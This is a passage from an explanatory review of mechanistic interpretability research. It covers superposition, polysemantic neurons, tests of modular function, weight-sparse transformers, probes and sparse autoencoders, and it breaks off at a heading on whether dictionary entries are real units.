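The pentagon also shows how superposition could produce polysemantic neurons. If feature 1 lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 or 0.31, depending on which of the five features is active. Setting the neuron to zero would erase feature 1 and distort the other four. (Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, for example if the features are at right angles to one another but not lined up with the neurons.)

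Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their toy model. Making one of the five features more common pushed the others away from it, and making it rare enough collapsed the pentagon into two pairs of opposite features, with the rare feature dropped.

### Features that occur together

Most of these experiments used independent features, whereas the properties of real text tend to occur in groups. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real word combinations. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to compress and rebuild this list.

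One study found that interference between features can be helpful. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap positively, so when both words appear, "December" raises the reconstructed value of "Christmas" and makes it more accurate. If all twelve months appear in a passage, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly reconstruct the word as present. "Beatles" is an extreme case. The network reconstructs it very poorly when it is the only word in the input, but in real passages, where it appears with words such as the band members' surnames, the reconstruction accounts for more than half of its variation. The context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained the word.

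This makes it harder to say what counts as a side effect of an intervention. If a researcher adds the "December" direction and the reading of "Christmas" rises, the edit may have been imprecise, or it may have activated a link that the network relies on.

Correlations also explain some of the shapes that researchers have found in language models, such as circles. "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and Prieto and colleagues' network arranged the twelve months in a similar circle. A linear readout could recover the months almost perfectly, even though no month's direction was at right angles to all the others.

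But a circle doesn't prove superposition. Networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, also form circles, although the numbers they add have no such correlations. These networks appear to calculate with sines and cosines, which trace a circle when plotted together. In support of this interpretation, Prieto and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 100 to 94 per cent when they kept only the subspace that carried the sines and cosines, and to 3 per cent when they removed only that subspace.

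Correlations may also determine whether separately trained networks arrange features in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the overlaps between class directions in ten small classifiers for each type of data. For 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the similarity between two networks averaged 0.17 when the input features were uncorrelated and 0.88 when correlations linked all of them (1 is a perfect match). If language models behave the same way, features that interfere with one another in one training run will often do so in the next.

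### Computing with overlapping features

A network must also compute new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse, the network learned to share neurons between them. If a shared neuron wrongly activated an output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

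*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a task called universal AND to show how far such sharing can go. The input is a list of on/off features, and the network must make it possible to read whether both features are on for every pair, such as "the text is in French" and "the text is about law". The obvious solution uses a separate neuron to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for each pair, which requires 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

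In their construction, each neuron instead receives a random selection of the input features, all with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1. It therefore activates whenever at least two of its inputs are on. To find out whether A and B are both on, we average the activations of all the neurons that receive both. Suppose there are 20 of these:

- If only A and B are on, each of the 20 neurons outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1.
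- If only A and C are on, a neuron activates only if it also receives C. If one of the 20 does, the average is 0.05.
- If only C and D are on, a neuron activates only if it receives all four features, and there is probably no such neuron among the 20.

Each neuron contributes to many pairs of features, and each pair uses many neurons. If there is a fixed limit on how many features are on at once, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the input features are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

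These results describe what happens as the number of features becomes very large, and they are little guide to networks of realistic size. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithm is raised to the eighth power, and that for a million features (log₂(1,000,000))⁸ is about 25 billion. That is fewer than the 500 billion pairs that a million features can form, but far more than the number of neurons in any real layer.

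Interference would also build up if a network repeated such calculations over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate them with layers that correct errors by pushing values near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1. If trained networks do something similar, a small change to an activation should have little effect, because the next layers would remove it. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, in which changing the activations hardly affected the output until the change exceeded a certain size. They call this weak evidence for error correction. The experiment also suggests that an intervention can fail simply because it is too small.

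They also show that a linear reader can recover the AND of every pair of features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Because such a layer is untrained, being able to read "French and about law" from a trained model is no evidence that the model has learned to compute that combination, let alone that it uses the result.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how much a network can compute this way. Suppose we want a network design whose weights we can set to compute any chosen list of *M* pairwise ANDs, in any order. There are *M*! possible orders, so the weights must hold about *M* log *M* bits to specify one of them. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least about *M* log *M* weights. A network with a fixed number of layers, each *w* neurons wide, has a number of weights proportional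 to *w*², so *w* must be at least about √(*M* log *M*).

Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit, with a width of about √*M* × log *M*. Ignoring constant factors, computing a million features takes between 4,500 and 20,000 neurons, while storing a million sparse features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log₂(1,000,000), which is about 20. So the number of weights is a better guide than the number of neurons to how many features a network can compute.

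The bound applies to a design that must handle every list of pairs, and any single function may need fewer neurons. Universal AND is consistent with the bound even though it needs few neurons for many pairs. It always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to specify a particular list.

None of these proofs shows that training finds such solutions, and Shi and colleagues describe a case in which training only appeared to find one. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target output. When they removed this mixing, the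 advantage disappeared.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network handled all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. They tested this code by transferring one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output moved to the second feature. This is good causal evidence for computation in superposition, but only in a very small network with an unusual training objective.

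### The evidence from language models

Direct evidence from language models is harder to obtain because nobody has a list of their true features. Shi and colleagues review a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for neurons that detect particular compound words. In early layers, individual neurons distinguished a compound from other phrases that shared one of its words, but they also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from all other word combinations in the data. We would expect this if features shared neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

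A less direct argument comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as the model gets larger. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others. When the network stored only the most common features, its error depended on how often the others occurred. When it stored all the features with some overlap, the error came mainly from interference. Squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the layer's width. For a wide range of feature frequencies, the error shrank at the same rate, so doubling the width halved it.

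Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features, each represented by a direction in the model's output matrix. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/*m*. The part of the models' error that depends on size fell in proportion to 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

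The striking agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The output matrix must have overlapping directions because it represents more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/*m*, so the overlaps alone don't show that training arranged the directions carefully. The wider models were also deeper, which could have contributed to the fall in error. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues measured tokens in the output matrix, not the abstract features in the middle layers that interpretability researchers usually want to find.

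Liu and colleagues found that weight decay, a common training rule that keeps weights small, reduces superposition, while Prieto and colleagues found that it encourages the helpful kind of overlap between features. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues used independent features and Prieto and colleagues used correlated ones. Language models learn from correlated data, so toy models with independent features may be a poor guide to how language models respond to weight decay.

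Many researchers also take the success of sparse autoencoders as a sign of superposition. An autoencoder that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet used about 12 million directions, many of which seemed to have a clear meaning. But researchers choose how many directions the autoencoder can use, and several directions may describe the same feature, so 12 million is not a count of the model's features. Hänni and colleagues consider it unclear how much such results support the superposition hypothesis.

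To confirm the hypothesis for a middle layer of a language model, researchers would have to identify more features than the layer has dimensions and show that a single decoder can recover all of them. They would also have to intervene on these features to show that the model uses them. No one has done this. It is also uncertain whether most features in language models are sparse, as the theory requires, or many are active at once. Some features may not be single directions, as the circle of months suggests. Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model it accounts for.

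## Whether each neuron has one function: the case for and against

The neuron is the most convenient unit for an experiment, because researchers don't have to search for it and can set it to any value. If most neurons had a single function, we could find out what a network uses by testing them one at a time. Superposition is one reason to doubt that most do. Neuroscientists were debating the same question about brains long before anyone applied the idea of superposition to language models.

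"One function" can mean that a neuron responds to only one property, which neuroscientists call selectivity, or that it contributes to only one of the system's abilities. A neuron may respond only to cats and still contribute nothing to recognising them. Some of the apparent conflict in the evidence comes from treating selectivity as a measure of contribution.

### The case for single-function neurons

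In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, which held that the brain uses as few active cells as possible to represent what we perceive. In his view, each high-level cell stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and faster firing means that thing is more likely to be present. A whole scene still takes many cells, just as a description takes many words.

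In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found similar cells in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Such "concept cells" are probably less specific than they look. The researchers could show each patient only about a hundred pictures, and a cell that responds to one of them may well respond to many things they didn't show. Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that each cell responds to 50 to 150 objects, assuming that a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000.

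Giving each feature its own neuron has another advantage in artificial networks, because their nonlinear functions act on each neuron separately. Suppose a layer has to replace negative values of two quantities, x and y, with zero. If each quantity has its own neuron, a ReLU does this. But if one neuron holds x + y and the other holds x − y, the ReLU can give the wrong result. For x = 1 and y = −1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the ReLU changes neither. Half their difference, which represents y, is still −1 when it should be 0.

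The best evidence for single-function units comes from interventions. David Bau and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Each unit is a detector applied at every position in the picture, and many units responded to recognisable objects. Removing the four units that mattered most for "ski resort" reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from about 81 to 64 per cent (guessing would score 50). In another network, which generates pictures, switching off the units for trees removed trees from the pictures.

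Recent support also comes from language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. This makes neurons a practical unit for tracing a behaviour, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single function, since the same neuron may be among the few behind many different behaviours.

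### The case against

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart set out the main alternative, distributed representation, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Ten on/off neurons can represent only ten things if each thing has its own neuron, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. Similar things can also have similar patterns, so what a network learns about dogs partly carries over to wolves. However, patterns are hard to tell apart when several things are present at once.

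Paul Smolensky argued in the same year that concepts correspond to such patterns, and that neurons are only one possible set of coordinates for describing a network's activity. In a purely linear network these sets of coordinates are equivalent, but Smolensky recognised that nonlinear functions break the equivalence. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly nonlinear functions favour individual neurons in practice.

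Many neurons in the brain respond to combinations of variables, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and then respond as the current task required. Many cells responded to particular combinations of task and picture, and these responses were not just the sum of a response to the task and a response to the picture.

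Mixed cells can make a task possible. Suppose an animal has to press a lever when a rule signal r and a picture signal p, each +1 or −1, are equal. A downstream neuron that only adds up weighted inputs can't do this with one neuron for r and one for p, because no choice of weights and threshold separates the equal cases from the unequal ones. Add a third neuron, m, which is 1 when both signals are +1 and otherwise 0. Now

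−r − p + 4m − 1

is +1 whenever the signals are equal and −1 whenever they differ. In the monkeys, activity became less varied in this respect on trials where they made mistakes. This suggests that they relied on the mixed cells, although it is only a correlation.

The neuron m arguably still has a single function, detecting a combination. Polysemantic neurons are a harder case because they respond to unrelated properties. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to work on image networks in 2016 and 2017. One neuron from that period responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

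Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested whether selective neurons matter more to a network's accuracy. They measured how much more strongly each neuron in several image classifiers responded to the class that activated it most than to the others, then removed neurons to see how far accuracy fell. A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of the fall in accuracy.

This result and Bau's need not conflict, because the two experiments measured different things. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class out of 365 by 17 percentage points, that alone lowers average accuracy by less than 0.05 points. Bolei Zhou and colleagues repeated the test later in 2018 and confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it helps predict the damage to individual classes. So selective units can have specific functions without being especially important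 to the network as a whole. Hu and colleagues likewise treat selectivity and causal contribution as separate questions.

### Whether a part keeps its function in every context

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about whole areas of the brain. Broca's area, famous for its role in speech, is also active when people plan movements or listen to music. Michael Anderson calls this neural reuse. In 2010 he argued that evolution and learning tend to put existing areas to new uses instead of building new ones. He also distinguished an area's working, the operation it performs, from its uses, the tasks that operation contributes to. Broca's area might have a single working, such as putting elements in order, and many uses.

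The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston recommended in 2005 that researchers look for such general descriptions. But a description general enough to cover every use may predict very little about any of them. Daniel Burnston (2016) argues instead that an area's function depends on context. For example, textbooks describe the visual area MT as a motion area, but its cells also carry information about depth and other properties under suitable conditions.

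Joseph McCaffrey (2015) rejects both positions as general rules. He argues that some parts perform the same operation everywhere and others perform different operations in different contexts, so researchers have to find out which kind each part is. This seems the most sensible position for artificial networks, where this is fairly easy to test. A trained neuron always applies the same formula to its inputs, but the effect of its output depends on the rest of the network. A researcher can write down a neuron's supposed function after studying one set of inputs, then use it to predict the effect of interventions on another set. If every new set of inputs requires a new description, the claim that the neuron has a single function has failed.

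### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can look polysemantic even when the layer has plenty of room, simply because the features are at right angles but not lined up with the neurons. Sometimes the computation itself calls for mixed neurons. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

with some neurons that respond to the sum and others that respond to the difference. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that the "sum" neurons respond to both. But the network has only two quantities to represent, and each neuron has a clear function once we describe it in the right terms.

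A neuron that is active for "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money may also seem to have two functions when it is only responding to the word. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), earlier work did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word with several senses.

The method of counting polysemantic neurons can also inflate their number. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) listed the 30 per cent of GPT-2 neurons most active for each class of text, and counted a neuron as polysemantic if it appeared on more than one list. The lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 30 per cent, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be on both lists despite having one function.

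Other neurons really are polysemantic, but only by accident. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Lecomte and colleagues examined this incidental polysemanticity, which can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Because training starts from random weights, two features may happen to start closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a training rule that rewards sparse activity, can then preserve this arrangement. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons, we would expect about five of the 4,950 pairs of features to share a neuron, since each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance. At least 900 neurons would remain unused. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

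A rotation can separate features that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons, but it can't give each feature its own neuron when there are more features than neurons.

### Separate functions in shared neurons

Even if every neuron serves several functions, the network's functions may still be separate. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* using double dissociation, the standard evidence in neuropsychology that two functions rely on different mechanisms. It requires that damage to one part harms only the first function and damage to another part harms only the second.

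Saha and colleagues re-express the activation vector h as z = Qh and divide z into a block for each function and a residual block for everything else. They compare three kinds of map Q:

- a permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons;
- an orthogonal map rotates the space, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to one another;
- a general invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the space, so the blocks need not be at right angles.

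They train Q so that a simple readout from each block can perform the corresponding task. Then they run the network, set one block to zero at every time step, convert the result back into ordinary activations and measure accuracy on both tasks. The double dissociation index is

DDI = max(0, min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂))

where S₁ and S₂ are the intended drops in accuracy and C₁ and C₂ are the unintended drops on the other task.

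One experiment used recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps. Each network received noisy motion and colour signals and a cue indicating which signal to report. The table shows its accuracy after different removals, using a general linear map.

| Block removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
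| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. This is a high score, because guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so a drop can hardly exceed 37 points. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero. Removing the residual block reduced accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the two functions also share some components.

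Single directions in these networks also accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in the motion and colour signals. Removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a point. The effect of removing a block of dimensions grew with the block's size and levelled off at about 15 to 20 dimensions.

The main experiment used 256-neuron networks that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They compared networks whose nonlinear function was softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) with networks that used tanh (which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1).

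| Units removed | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even the best assignment of neurons found by a search reached only 0.08. A researcher who tested only neurons would have concluded that the two tasks could not be separated.

Softplus and tanh both act on each neuron separately, so this property alone does not produce single-function neurons. Softplus may produce them because it almost eliminates negative values, which lets a neuron switch off for one task. Tanh treats positive and negative values alike and is nearly linear around zero, where rotating the coordinates makes little difference. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

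The controls make it unlikely that the method created a false dissociation, which a flexible enough map could do. In the motion and colour networks, the properly trained maps scored 0.261, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on average and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The method also didn't separate tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The highest score for any such pair was 0.052.

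A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the search does not seem to find the best solution every time. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. But in the softplus networks, the linear map scored 0.70 and the rotation 0.73.

The abstract also reports dissociations "under subspace ablation" in vision and language models, but the evidence for these consists of retrieval tests. Saha and colleagues took 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles and looked up each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in a "style" subspace and a "content" subspace. In one vision model, Swin-Base, searching the style subspace returned 16 times as many style matches as searching the content subspace, which returned 5 times as many content matches. Selecting whole neurons instead of subspaces gave ratios close to 1. The result held for most types of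 vision model but not for the ResNet family. Similar tests separated grammar from meaning in three language models.

These results, like those from a probe, show that a linear map can separate the information. They don't show that removing the style subspace would leave object recognition intact, or that removing the grammar subspace would harm only grammar. Saha and colleagues describe behavioural tests as a natural next step. So far, the only causal evidence for separate functions in shared neurons comes from the small recurrent networks.

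### Training networks to have single-function units

Researchers can also try to train networks whose neurons have fewer functions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many computations. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

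The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could perform the task while every other component was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall error. Removing only the components in the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

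In one language model, a circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These neurons are about as close to having a single function as any found in a language model, but the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. Across the whole training data, only some of the circuit's components had exactly one meaning. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several components that also had other functions.

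Gao and colleagues used their understanding of a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because current chips are designed for dense matrices. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but according to Barez and colleagues, keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable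 dense ones.

Small circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely replicated the finding about circuit size, but also applied the same search to a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". Some components also changed their role once the search had removed the others. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit. These results count against the search method, not against sparse training. Drori replaced the removed activations with zeros, and using averages instead might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits.

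Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by testing single weights across general text instead of searching for a circuit. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent. On text not used to write the rules, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had rules that reliably passed, compared with 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

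Most of the remaining weights in sparse models still have no simple description, although the rules could refer only to nearby words and would have missed more abstract functions. Whether a neuron has one function also depends on how detailed the description is. One neuron in the experiment responded mainly to numbers, which could count as one function, but the rules for its nine input weights distinguished between numbers with one, two and three digits.

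A less drastic approach limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the 8 most active could pass on their values for each token. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model with the same error and 50 per cent for guessing. The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the gain in interpretability required an MLP eight times as wide.

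Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined contributions from about 150 sparse neurons, many of them unrelated. This is good evidence that compression can produce polysemantic neurons from features learned on real text. But the dense layer learned only to copy a sparse one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the polysemanticity in ordinary models comes from compression.

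Many large language models already use another kind of sparsity, called mixture-of-experts, in which a layer contains many separate MLPs (the experts) and sends each token to only a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studied 12 such models and found experts specialised enough to label, including one for the typesetting language LaTeX. It suggests that even sparser routing might lead to single-function units, but does not claim that today's experts have only one function. An expert is much larger than a neuron, and Korznikov and colleagues regard the units inside these models as still polysemantic.

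## Finding candidate features: probes, sparse autoencoders and weight decomposition

If many neurons serve several functions, researchers need another way to choose what to test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start from a concept, such as grammatical number, and use probes to look for the part of the network that carries it. Or they can break the network into parts, using sparse autoencoders or weight decomposition, and then work out what each part does. These methods only produce candidates, and further tests are needed to show whether the network uses them.

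### Probes

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For grammatical number, training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for plural subjects and close to 0 for singular ones. The direction w is then the candidate feature.

The direction that best reads a property may differ from the one along which the network stores it, so even an excellent probe can give the wrong direction for an intervention. Suppose a network stores number as +1 or −1 along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The best probe has weights of (1, −1), because their dot product with (1, 1) is zero and the unrelated feature therefore doesn't affect the reading. But adding (1, −1) to the activation vector would raise number by 2 and also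 lower the unrelated feature by 1.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding an answer that the network has computed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes identify parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear one predicts 60 per cent of the random labels correctly and a larger one predicts 90 per cent. Their selectivities are 35 and 5 points, so the linear probe's success is better evidence about the network.

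Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to measure how much information a vector carries about a property, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. But they also proved that this quantity says little about the network. A vector computed from a sentence can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. It almost certainly doesn't contain less either, because two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vector, so in principle the vector identifies the sentence. In symbols,

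I(T; R) = I(T; S)

where T is the property, R is the vector and S is the sentence, including the position of the word in question. A strong enough probe will thus find whatever the input contained. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it would apply equally to a network with random weights.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore measured how much information a vector adds to a simple baseline, the identity of the word. They tested BERT, a language model from Google, in eleven languages. BERT's vectors held more information about parts of speech than the baseline did in only five of the languages, probably because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. The vectors held more information about grammatical relations between words in every language, but at most 12 per cent more.

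Whether a network can use information depends on how easily its later layers can extract it, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that ease of extraction still needs a proper definition. Restricting the probe is a reasonable substitute if the restriction resembles what the next layer can compute. A linear probe only roughly matches that layer. For example, if a vector holds just two signals, each along its own direction, an MLP can compute whether they are equal, as in the lever task in the previous section, but a linear probe can't.

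Easily extracted information can still be useless to the network. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as tense could not help. Probes recovered these properties anyway. Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. In artificial tasks, probes also recovered properties that were only random noise in the training data. These properties are a real counterpart to the invented gender neuron, although the study did not intervene on them.

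### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only properties that a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which uses this list to rebuild x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the standard version, which in slightly simplified form is

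fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Each entry *i* in the dictionary has encoder weights eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ of length 1. Its activation is fᵢ, the reconstruction is x̂, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the average loss L, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, with strength λ. If the directions were not fixed at length 1, training could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

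This example uses the film review from the first section, with the activation vector (3, 4), and a dictionary of three entries. Every bias is −0.5, λ is 1 and c is zero.

| Entry | Decoder direction | Encoder weights | Dot product with (3, 4) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 4.5 |
| First neuron | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Second neuron | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |

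The reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75. The SAE could also have rebuilt the vector perfectly from the other two entries, with activations of 3 and 4, but the loss would then have been 7. The penalty thus favours a description with a single entry. It also makes the activation too low, an error researchers call shrinkage, because the correct value of 5 would give a loss of 5, which is higher than 4.75.

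A sparse autoencoder's training loss, like a probe's score, doesn't depend on the later layers. A dictionary entry is therefore a hypothesis about which directions are convenient for describing the activations, and the network may or may not use those directions.

The main variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity or what it has to predict.

| Variant | What changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Only the *k* largest activations survive for each token, and there is no penalty | Avoids shrinkage and fixes the number of active entries |
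| BatchTopK | The limit of *k* is an average over a batch of tokens | Allows more entries for complicated tokens |
| JumpReLU | An activation passes unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise becomes zero | Separates detecting a feature from measuring its strength |
| Matryoshka | The first part of the dictionary must rebuild the vector alone, as must successively larger parts | Preserves general features alongside specific ones |
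| Transcoder | The dictionary predicts an MLP's output from its input | Describes a step of computation instead of a stored state |

Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gives the best reconstructions at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning. They caution that better reconstruction does not reliably make a sparse autoencoder more useful for other tasks.

Transcoders come closer to describing what the network does, but they can approximate an MLP's output without computing it the same way. In one 18-layer model, researchers replaced every MLP with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each entry can contribute to several later layers. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

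### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

In May 2024 it was still uncertain whether SAEs would work on large commercial models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

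Some entries had abstract meanings. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception. Adding some of these directions to the activations changed Claude's behaviour in the expected way, which is better evidence of what a direction does than the examples that activate it.

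The study had clear limits. About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. The reconstructions missed up to a third of the variation, which could have included a feature that Claude used. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features captured the model's computation. For example, a deception feature could reflect either knowledge about lies or the act of telling one.

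### Whether dictionary entries are real units

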